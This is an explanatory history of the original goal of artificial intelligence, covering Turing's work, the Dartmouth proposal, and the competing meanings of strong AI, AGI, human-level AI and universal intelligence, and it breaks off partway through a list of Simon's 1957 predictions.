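# Strong AI, artificial general intelligence and AI-complete problems: the goal of matching any human intellectual task, and why research turned away from it

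## What was the original goal of artificial intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as reasoning, learning and using language. It developed in the 1940s and 1950s, when there were few electronic computers, and its founders wanted to build a machine that could do the intellectual tasks people can do, about as well as people do them. Researchers now call this human-level AI. They often call it "strong AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) too, though these terms don't always mean the same thing. An "AI-complete" problem is one so hard that solving it would amount to solving all of AI.

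By the 1980s most AI researchers had set aside the goal of matching any human intellectual task and were building systems for single tasks. By the 1990s many avoided talking about human-level machines at all. Researchers have since taken up the goal again, and people disagree about how far the systems of 2026 meet it. The field's founders were vaguer about what they wanted than one might expect.

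### Programs, search and learning

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out in order, unless an instruction sends it back to repeat earlier steps or on to different ones depending on a result so far. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) explained the idea through the "human computer", a clerk who calculates from a book of rules and has "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". A digital computer holds the rules in its memory, and a circuit does the clerk's work. Changing the rules gives the computer a different job without changing the machinery.

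Many problems require finding the right sequence of steps, such as the moves of a game or the lines of a proof. A program could try every sequence, but the number grows quickly. With thirty possible moves at each turn, looking six turns ahead in a game means examining 729 million lines of play. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to leave most of the possibilities untried. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, gave an example from chess in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). If a move would let the opponent take the queen, a player normally rejects it without considering the opponent's other replies. Rules of thumb can mislead, since a player occasionally wins by giving up the queen, but without them the search would take too long.

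A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. The procedure runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. A large language model is a very large learned model trained first to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before. Because people can put so many tasks in the form of text, one such model can be used for many of them.

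A specialised (or narrow) system does one task or works in one field of knowledge. A chess program may beat every human player yet be unable to take in a question about the weather. A general system can handle many kinds of task, including some that its builders did not anticipate. This difference in range is easy to overlook because the computer itself is general. The same machine can play chess and run a payroll, but somebody has to write a program for each. It could also run a general program, if someone managed to write one.

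### Turing's learning machine and the imitation game

On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer then being designed at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Jack Copeland, who edited the surviving text (Turing 1947, *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*), knows of no earlier public lecture that mentions computer intelligence. Much of the lecture concerns hardware, but in a letter of about the same time Turing told the cyberneticist Ross Ashby that he cared more about modelling the action of the brain than about practical computing.

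Near the end of the lecture, Turing addressed the complaint that a computer can only do what someone has instructed it to do. He said this was true of every computer so far but need not stay true. If the instructions could modify themselves, they might eventually change beyond recognition and still produce the kind of result the builders wanted, perhaps more efficiently. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more by his own work, and he felt one would have to call it intelligent. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," he told the mathematicians. He thought it would probably be quite easy to write instructions with which the ACE could beat an average chess player, but he would not have considered that very significant.

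Turing also answered an objection from logic. Mathematicians had proved that for certain logical systems no machine can distinguish every provable formula from every unprovable one. According to the objection, a human mathematician would keep inventing new methods until he found an answer. Turing replied that human mathematicians make mistakes while trying new methods, and nobody holds this against them. The theorems apply to a machine that must never be wrong, so they do not determine how intelligent a fallible machine could be.

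In his 1950 paper, Turing rejected the question "Can machines think?" as too vague to discuss and replaced it with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator who can only exchange typed messages with them has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, he restated the game with a man in the woman's role. That version is closer to what people now call the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a human.

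The rules of Turing's "imitation game" imply that the goal is general intellectual ability. The players type their answers, so looks, voice and strength don't count. The interrogator may ask about anything, so a machine that could only play chess would fail at the first question on another subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and an addition sum. The answer to the sum comes after thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. The error may well be deliberate, since Turing later remarks that a machine playing the game would introduce mistakes to avoid being identified by its accuracy.

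Turing admitted that the game might be unfair to machines, because one could think well but so differently from a person that it gave itself away. He called this objection very strong, but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine does succeed. He therefore treated success as much stronger evidence than failure. In a lecture, Professor Jefferson had raised the opposite worry, that a machine might write a good sonnet and feel nothing. Turing replied that by that standard, nobody could be sure that any other human being thinks either.

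Turing guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people could fill that in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he wrote, and he proposed writing a program for the mind of a child and then educating it. The experimenter would test how well one child machine learned, alter it and try again. Turing had already made some attempts, using rewards and punishments, but did not consider them a success.

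Turing's 1950 paper ends with the hope that machines will "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", which is the goal of human-level AI. Turing did not know where to begin. Some people favoured chess, while others wanted to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English, and he thought researchers should try both. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy credits Turing's 1947 lecture as apparently the first scientific discussion of human-level AI, but complains that the 1950 paper did not explain what anyone would have to do to achieve it. The complaint is fair if McCarthy meant that the paper lacked a design, but it did offer a strategy, which was to build a "child machine" and teach it.

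### The Dartmouth proposal

Artificial intelligence got its name and its founding document from a request for money to hold a summer study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics there, made the request on 31 August 1955 with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) began with the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so exactly that a machine could simulate it. The four researchers wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems "now reserved for humans", and they listed seven topics to study.

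1. **Automatic computers.** Present machines might be too slow and too small for the higher functions of the brain, but the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".
2. **Language.** Much of human thought might consist of manipulating words according to rules of reasoning and conjecture. Nobody had yet made this idea precise or worked out examples.
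3. **Neuron nets.** How should one arrange a set of idealised nerve cells so that they form concepts? There were partial results and too little theory.
4. **The size of a calculation.** Where a machine can check a proposed answer, it can solve the problem by trying all possible answers in order. Since this is hopelessly inefficient, the field needed a way to measure how much work a calculation takes.
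5. **Self-improvement.** A truly intelligent machine would probably work on improving itself, and some schemes for this deserved study.
6. **Abstractions.** The authors hoped to classify the kinds of abstraction and to describe how a machine might form them from sensory and other data.
7. **Randomness and creativity.** Creative thinking might differ from merely competent thinking by a dose of randomness under the guidance of intuition. They called this conjecture attractive and "clearly incomplete".

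The list is uneven. The third topic is the distant ancestor of today's large language models, the fourth is a mathematical problem that researchers could and did pursue without any interest in minds, and the seventh is a hunch. But all of the topics concern abilities useful in almost any task, and nobody proposed building a machine for a particular job.

### The argument from universality

Such plans seemed reasonable even though computers could barely hold a short program, in good part because of an argument that both Turing and the Dartmouth proposal relied on.

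1. A computer with enough memory can imitate any machine that someone has fully described.
2. The human brain is a machine.
3. So a computer with enough memory can imitate the human brain.

The first premise comes from Turing's mathematics and concerns machines that move in distinct steps from one state to another. His example is a wheel with three positions, a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights in one of the positions. A table of six entries, one for each combination of wheel position and lever setting, gives the wheel's next position, and a note of which position lights the lamp completes the description. A computer that holds this table in memory can look up the present state, find the next one and so reproduce everything the wheel does. A larger machine needs only a longer table. Turing had explained in the *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* that all the complexity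 goes into the description, so the universal machine that reads it can stay simple.

One might object to the second premise, and Turing conceded part of the objection. He wrote that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", because nerve impulses vary continuously and a small error in the size of one can make a large difference to the next. He replied with the example of a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which solves equations mechanically. A computer could not predict the exact figure the analyser would print for pi, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, mostly picking 3.14, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. The reply works, but it weakens the conclusion from the claim that a computer can copy a brain exactly to the claim that it can give the right sort of answer.

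Shannon made nearly the same argument at a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes at length in a study of early AI forecasts. Shannon then added two qualifications. One was that a machine imitating another usually runs far more slowly, because it has to work through a description of the other machine. Turing had not worried much about speed, since the parts of a 1950 computer worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. But Shannon pointed out that computers of the period did one small operation at a time, while a large fraction of the brain's neurons are active at once. With billions of cells working together, the computer's thousandfold advantage in speed was far from enough. Faster machines could ease this problem.

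His other proviso, which he thought the more important, was that a computer can imitate a machine only if somebody can describe that machine exactly and in all detail, and "this we cannot do for the human brain". Nobody knew the brain's circuitry, or even how its single components worked. The first premise covers only machines that someone has fully described, and the second premise, that the brain is a machine, doesn't supply a description. It follows only that a computer could imitate the brain if people knew enough about the brain to tell the computer how. If the brain is a machine, then nothing in the nature of computers rules out human-level AI, but the argument doesn't show an engineer what to build.

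Human-level AI may not require a description of the brain. McCarthy later distinguished two approaches. One is to understand the human intellect well enough to simulate it, which, by Shannon's proviso, has to wait for progress in psychology and neurophysiology. The other is to study the problems that the world presents to any intelligent being, and to write programs that solve them by whatever means. Turing's child machine also avoids describing the brain, since the experimenter has to describe only the beginner and the lessons. Turing expected the teacher to remain "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Neither McCarthy's second approach nor Turing's is guaranteed to work. The universality argument implies that a computer can run the right program once it exists, but not that people can write that program or produce it by training. The Dartmouth conjecture simply assumes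 that the exact descriptions can be found.

### What one summer was to achieve

The four founders asked for ten men to work together for two months. McCarthy had heard of summer workshops on defence problems, and thought that enough clever people in one place could make substantial progress. They promised "a significant advance" on one or more of their problems if a carefully chosen group worked on it together for a summer. This was bold, but they did not promise to build a thinking machine in that time. The founders made their dated predictions of human-level machines on other occasions.

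The proposal leaves a good deal open. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the introduction contains no explanation of what human intelligence is and no argument that machines can have it. It also gives no test of success, such as the imitation game, and does not explain how the seven lines of work would be combined in one machine. The proposal never states outright that the goal is a machine able to do every intellectual task a person can do. Brooks has no doubt that human-level intelligence was the inspiration from the start, and the conjecture about every feature of intelligence is hard to read any other way, but this is still an interpretation. A researcher who spent the next thirty years on programs that prove theorems could claim, with some justification, to be carrying out the proposal.

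The Dartmouth workshop took place in the summer of 1956. *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011), a history based on unpublished archives, calls it the official "birthplace" of AI. McCarthy, who organised it, was disappointed with it as collective research, and told the Computer History Museum that his hopes for the summer had been "very much over optimistic". People came for different periods, and he thought they were almost certainly never all there together. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whom he considered the furthest ahead, stayed only a few days.

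Some good ideas did come out of it. Minsky suggested that a program for proving geometry theorems should use a diagram and try to prove only statements that are true in it. This is a pure form of heuristic search, since the diagram rules out many statements that aren't worth trying to prove. Rochester liked the idea enough to have Herbert Gelernter, a new PhD, work on it at IBM.

### Why "artificial intelligence"?

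McCarthy gave more than one account of the name "artificial intelligence". In the oral history he made the choice sound almost accidental. He said he had to call the workshop something and had a vague feeling that he had heard the phrase before, though he never traced it.

*The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (Artzi, 2025) quotes the historians Margaret Boden and Pamela McCorduck, who describe a more deliberate choice of name. When McCarthy and Shannon were editing a book of papers together, McCarthy wanted a title that hinted at intelligence, but Shannon found such phrases too flashy and insisted on *Automata Studies*. The papers they received were mostly narrow mathematics about automata, with little on language, games or McCarthy's other interests. McCarthy concluded that a modest title attracts modest papers, so he chose an unmistakable one, "artificial intelligence", for Dartmouth.

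Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, already had a large following and a famous leader in the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In a book review reproduced in *John McCarthy and the 'AI' schism from 'cybernetics'* (2024), McCarthy wrote that one reason for inventing the term "artificial intelligence" was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'", whose concentration on analog feedback he thought misguided. Mishra (2024), in *What's in a name?*, says McCarthy also feared that Wiener, who was possessive about his ideas and had already clashed with Shannon, would dominate any meeting on cybernetics.

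These accounts are broadly consistent, though McCarthy made his statements long after the event, and people remember their motives as neater than they were. Newell and Simon preferred "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence", and by McCorduck's account some of the Dartmouth participants never stopped objecting to the latter phrase. Yet in March 1956, months before the workshop, Newell and Simon had written in their addition to the proposal that much of their work came "under the heading of artificial intelligence".

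## What do "strong AI", "human-level AI" and "AGI" mean?

"Artificial intelligence" covers both a chess program and a machine that could do everything a person can. Between the 1970s and the 2000s, researchers came up with several names for the more ambitious machine. These names weren't originally synonyms, and "strong AI" had nothing to do with how many tasks a machine can perform.

### General intelligent action

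Newell and Simon proposed the "physical symbol system hypothesis" in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, printed in March 1976. The hypothesis is that anything that shows general intelligence will turn out to be a physical symbol system, and that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence.

A physical symbol system is a machine that stores patterns, combines them into larger expressions, and creates, alters, copies and destroys these expressions. An expression can stand for an object, which means the machine can use it to affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. It can also stand for a process, which the machine can then carry out. General-purpose computers closely resemble such a system.

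Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean the same scope of intelligence that we see in human action. A system with this intelligence can, in any real situation, behave in a way that suits its own ends and adapts to the demands of the environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity". Allowing for limits is reasonable because people have them too, but Newell and Simon did not say how tight the limits may be, so it is unclear whether a machine that handled every situation at a hundredth of human speed would qualify.

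The hypothesis goes further than the argument from universality, which implies only that a computer could imitate the brain once somebody had described it. Newell and Simon also predicted what kind of machine the brain would turn out to be. They compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, a short general statement that helps scientists know what to look for, and they accepted that evidence could refute it. People who reject the hypothesis can still call the goal "general intelligent action", because the phrase describes what a system can do, not how it does it.

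### Searle's strong and weak AI

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) as the name of a claim about minds. He distinguished two views of what researchers achieve when they simulate human thinking on a computer. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state their hypotheses precisely and test them. Searle had no objection to this view. According to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" that literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them.

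His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a person would answer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same kind of answer because it held a description of what normally happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI concluded that the program understood the story.

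Searle replied with a thought experiment, the Chinese Room. He knows no Chinese, and imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that they read as answers, which are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what the computer does without understanding a word, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. According to the "systems reply", which Searle heard at Berkeley, the man is only part of a system that includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders say that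 the memorised system might understand Chinese even though the man does not. Searle objects that their only evidence is that the answers are right, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. That is a fair complaint, but Searle in turn assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing within him can, which is what these defenders deny.

Whoever is right, the Chinese Room argument implies no limit on what computers can do. Searle assumed that the room's answers were perfect and asked only whether producing them involved understanding. He believed that brains are machines that think, and that another machine with the same causal powers would think too. But he denied that a program could be sufficient for thought by itself.

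### Strong AI as the opposite of narrow AI

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" differently, to mean "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence". He used "narrow" AI for machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence "for specific tasks", such as routing e-mail, diagnosing heart disease, and flying and landing aeroplanes. *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes these definitions from an essay Kurzweil had just published in Forbes magazine.

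In this loose sense, strong AI is an engineering problem, and the definition doesn't require the machine to understand anything in Searle's sense. Kurzweil estimated that matching all the regions of the brain would take about ten quadrillion calculations a second, and expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 by around 2020. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), the remaining controversy was over the algorithms, which Kurzweil proposed to find by reverse-engineering the brain.

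The opposite of "strong" changed as well. Searle's weak AI is a modest view of what computer models are good for, and a researcher could hold it about a model of any ability. Kurzweil's narrow AI is a class of programs. Writers who use "weak AI" to mean narrow AI are applying Searle's term to Kurzweil's category.

### Artificial general intelligence

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed technique of building things molecule by molecule. His main worry was that self-replicating factories, or a military industry run entirely by AI, would set off an arms race that no balance of power could stabilise.

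Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge. They must also be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. They need not be modelled on the brain, and they "do not have to be 'conscious'".

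Gubrud could leave consciousness out because he was writing about a military danger that depends only on whether machines can do people's work. People limit how fast a country can arm and fight, since they get tired, make mistakes, go home to rest and sometimes resist being sent into senseless wars. A machine that could replace them everywhere would remove these limits, and copies of it would not need twenty years of schooling.

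Few people took up the phrase from Gubrud. It spread through the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who recounts this in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. In about 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial, presumably because it implied that other AI was not real. He e-mailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, so Legg's suggestion appears to have been independent.

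Goertzel and Pennachin had two objections to the term "strong AI". First, its opposite is "weak AI", which they considered a needlessly insulting name for existing systems, since Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was rather strong at chess. Kurzweil had avoided this by pairing "strong" with "narrow", but they didn't find that satisfactory. Second, philosophers already used "strong AI" for Searle's thesis. Goertzel paraphrases that thesis as the view that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume it has one. Searle's own claim was that the right program is enough to make a mind, whereas Goertzel's version concerns what we may infer from behaviour. The objection holds for either version, because both are about minds and the book was about abilities.

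The term "AGI" had the advantages that it contained the familiar "AI" and recalled the "g factor", the general intelligence that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. But Goertzel also found fault with each of its three words. "Artificial" suggests a tool, and not every AGI would be a tool. "Intelligence" has no clear definition outside some very abstract mathematics. "General" is too strong, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. People aren't fully general by that standard either, so the word has to mean "more general", without specifying how much more.

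Sources give different publication dates for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel dates it to 2005, and citations often give 2007. The publisher's record lists the hardcover as published on 30 November 2006 and the electronic edition on 17 January 2007, with a copyright date of 2007. The book therefore first appeared in late 2006, about four years after Legg suggested the title.

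In the book, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that this body of work had never had a name and that they were naming it AGI. They meant research that differed from the rest of AI by explicitly aiming to engineer general intelligence in the short term. Gubrud had used the term for a kind of machine. People still use it both ways, so a laboratory that "works on AGI" may be far from building such a machine.

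### One machine under several names

If a machine could do every job a person can do, from keeping accounts to counselling couples, at least as well as a person, it would be an AGI by Gubrud's definition and strong AI in Kurzweil's loose sense. If it did all this without any understanding or experience, it would not be strong AI in Searle's sense, because it would have no mind.

A believer in Searle's strong AI might object that a program able to do all that would have to understand what it was doing. That may be true, but it needs an argument, and an employer could check the machine's accounts without settling the question. A program could also be strong AI in Searle's sense without being human-level AI. If Schank's program had really understood stories about restaurants, it would have been strong AI, even though it was useless for almost everything else.

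"Human-level AI" avoids the question of minds but is hard to define. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, points out that mental skills are diverse. If a human-level machine has to be at least as good as a person at every skill, the first one to qualify will be far better than people at many of them, and so will not look human-level. The term could instead mean a machine that is competitive with a person, better at some things and worse at others. AI Impacts considers this hard to define meaningfully, since companies would already pay more for some machines than for a human. Cost also matters. A machine that matched an accountant but cost a million dollars an hour to run would be human-level in ability but would not replace any accountants.

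### The employment test

A common complaint about AGI is that the idea is too vague to say much about. In response, *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offers four possible tests, apparently in increasing order of difficulty: a demanding form of the Turing test, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, earning a university degree by attending classes like human students, and the "employment test". The essay leans towards the employment test, which Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed in 2005.

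Nilsson's lecture slides present the employment test and the Turing test as possible ways to tell whether a computer is intelligent. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the employment test proposal at length. To pass the employment test, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. Progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson gave a sample of 22 jobs from an American job listing.

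The sample includes a geographer, a paralegal and a computer programmer, but also a dishwasher, a roofer's helper and a home health aide. The employment test therefore requires physical work, which Turing's typed imitation game does not, and a program that could do every desk job but nothing else would fail. Nilsson expected even colleagues striving for human-level AI to protest that the test was far too difficult. He would reply by asking what they thought human-level AI meant: "After all, humans do all of those things."

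MIRI notes that Nilsson later relaxed one condition, requiring only that people could automate the jobs, not that they had done so. This was partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. The change is sensible because employers may keep a human receptionist simply because customers like one, which is no evidence about what machines can do.

MIRI suggests making the test more exact with a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. MIRI concedes that this is a bit unfair to the machine, since no single person could pass every exam, but replies that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each. A machine with general intelligence, near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could presumably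 learn the skills much faster.

A more serious weakness, to my mind the main one, would be easy to miss.

The fraction of jobs that AI can do does not distinguish one general machine from a thousand specialised programs that each do one job. MIRI describes a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs, which would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most others. Even if its builders added programs until it covered every job on the list, it might still be unable to apply what it had learned in one job to a new one. A test of generality would therefore have to include jobs that the builders had not prepared for.

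### Universal intelligence

Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, also helped devise a measure of intelligence that does not refer to humans. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) took the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and turned it into a formula.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a program, and the environment is whatever it deals with. At each turn, the environment supplies an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and receives a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. Rewards make it unnecessary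 to explain the goal in words, as food does in animal training.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has a high one, because hardly any program shorter than the string itself will produce it. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

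There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted agents to gain, on average, from reasoning in this way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a motivation for the measure. The argument does have a gap, because the razor is advice to an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in, and it is a further step to say that success in a simple environment should count for more.

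In a simple example with only three environments, whose complexities are 2, 3 and 5, the weights are 0.25, 0.125 and about 0.031.

| Agent | Reward where K = 2 | Reward where K = 3 | Reward where K = 5 | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.203 |
| Specialist in the K = 3 environment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Specialist in the simplest environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

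The generalist scores higher than one specialist and lower than the other, though both specialists are equally narrow. The simplest environment has about three fifths of the total weight, so an agent that masters it and fails everywhere else scores higher than one that does moderately well everywhere. The score therefore depends on which environments an agent is good at, as well as how many.

Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue as their example of a specialist. They argue that it would score very low, below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards after which observations. Deep Blue can only play chess, which has a small weight because it is complex. An equally inflexible machine that played a much simpler game would score higher.

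An agent needs breadth to score near the top of the scale. In the toy case, a perfect agent scores 0.406, and no agent can score above 0.281 without earning some reward in both of the simpler environments. Legg and Hutter similarly claim that an agent with a very high score on the full measure must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. But when two agents are of middling ability, the less general one may score higher.

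The ranking can also depend on the programming language. K is the length of a program for a chosen "reference machine", so changing the machine can change K. Legg and Hutter point out that this change never exceeds a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. A few bits matter for a very simple environment, though hardly for a long string. If a new reference machine raised the complexity of the simplest environment in the toy case from 2 to 4 and left the others unchanged, the specialist in that environment would drop to 0.063 and the generalist only to 0.109, so the generalist would now rank higher.

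Hutter had earlier described the agent that achieves the highest possible score, and called it AIXI. At each step, AIXI weights each environment consistent with its history by that environment's simplicity and fit to the history, then picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment, and even if one could, the remaining calculation would be impractically long. For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition, not a practical test. A tester could approximate an agent's score with a finite sample of environments.

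Legg and Hutter were also unsure how well a human would do. People should cope with extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well. Universal intelligence therefore has a theoretical maximum but no known human level. Nilsson's list of jobs was designed to mark that level.

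## Why did the founders expect success within a generation?

In the late 1950s and the 1960s, several leading AI researchers announced that machines would do most human intellectual work within twenty or thirty years. They based this forecast on a few programs that did tasks that had always required an educated person, such as proving theorems. The programs worked, but people inferred too much from them. The optimism was also less widespread than the famous quotations suggest.

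### A theorem prover and a checkers player

Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw created the Logic Theorist in 1956. It searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic. The first theorem in chapter 2 is that a statement which implies its own negation is false. The proof starts from the axiom that "p or p" implies p. Since p can be any statement, replacing it with "not-p" shows that "not-p or not-p" implies not-p. *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" means "p implies not-p", and the theorem follows.

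Anyone can check those steps, but finding them is harder because there are several axioms and infinitely many expressions to substitute into them. The Logic Theorist used rules of thumb, some of which Pamela McCorduck describes in *Allen Newell*, a chapter of *This Could Be Important*. One was to start from the theorem, find something that would be enough to prove it, and try to prove that instead, since it might be easier.

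The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, one of the program's proofs was more elegant than Russell and Whitehead's own, and the three researchers tried to publish it in a short article that listed the program as a co-author. But in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, finished in October 1960, Minsky described the theorems that machines were then proving as "of rather undistinguished character".

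Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that played checkers (draughts). By Minsky's figures, following every line of play would involve about 10^40 choices of move, so the program looked only a few moves ahead. It scored each position it reached and worked back from there, on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the move that was worst for the program. Suppose move A lets the opponent choose between positions scored 9 and 1, and move B between positions scored 5 and 4. A is then worth 1 and B is worth 4, so the program plays B.

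Samuel's program also stored positions that it had already evaluated. When it reached one of them again at the limit of its lookahead, the stored score already reflected several further moves, so the program in effect searched deeper with the same amount of computation. Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, called this method "seemingly pedestrian" in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) but found its effects powerful. He reported that the program eventually played like a good county player, far better than Samuel himself. This helped to discredit the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in". Turing had imagined a machine that would surpass its teacher as a good pupil does, and Samuel's program did so at checkers.

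Progress also seemed fast. In a 1961 panel discussion quoted by Muehlhauser, Minsky said that the IBM 704 computer was solving problems ten times harder than it had two or three years earlier. The computer model was the same, so the gain must have come largely from better programs. The 704 was nearly three million times slower than a 2015 smartphone, but Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that one with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas.

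### Chess as the core of intelligence

Newell, Shaw and Simon, who also worked on chess, wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, later recalled an explicit faith among the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that these could be isolated in chess as easily as anywhere else and then applied to other things. Feigenbaum and McCorduck add that somebody should have thought of all the brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional and all the brilliant people who play mediocre chess.

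The reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Chess and mathematical proof are among the most difficult things that people do.
2. Programs have begun to do them.
3. Most other human activities are easier, so programs should soon be able to do those as well.

The last step assumes that tasks are difficult for machines in the same order as for people. But people judge a task's difficulty by the effort they notice, and they notice little in what they have practised all their lives. Michie made this point about robots. An amateur can see that a Grandmaster's chess is deep, but there are no human amateurs at finding their way around a room or putting things together by hand. Michie wrote that every man is "a Grandmaster at these tasks" but thinks they are simple because nobody has told him so.

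Michie compared the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon with a machine that could go down to the tobacconist's and back. The Moon trip was easier to program because a few equations describe everything that can happen to the spacecraft, and engineers could prepare a routine for every likely situation. Nobody can write down in advance everything that might happen on the way to the tobacconist's, where the stairs may be blocked, the front door may be locked, and there are other people about.

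Michie was writing after more than fifteen years of experience, but Shannon, whom Muehlhauser quotes, had made a similar observation in 1961. Shannon said that computers did long numerical calculations easily but had unusual difficulty with pattern recognition, judgement and insight, which is nearly the reverse of what people find easy and hard.

Another weakness of the argument from chess is that a machine may not need general intelligence to play well, even if people do. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

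### Simon's predictions of 1957 and 1960

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave an after-dinner speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Newell had written it together, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon made four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
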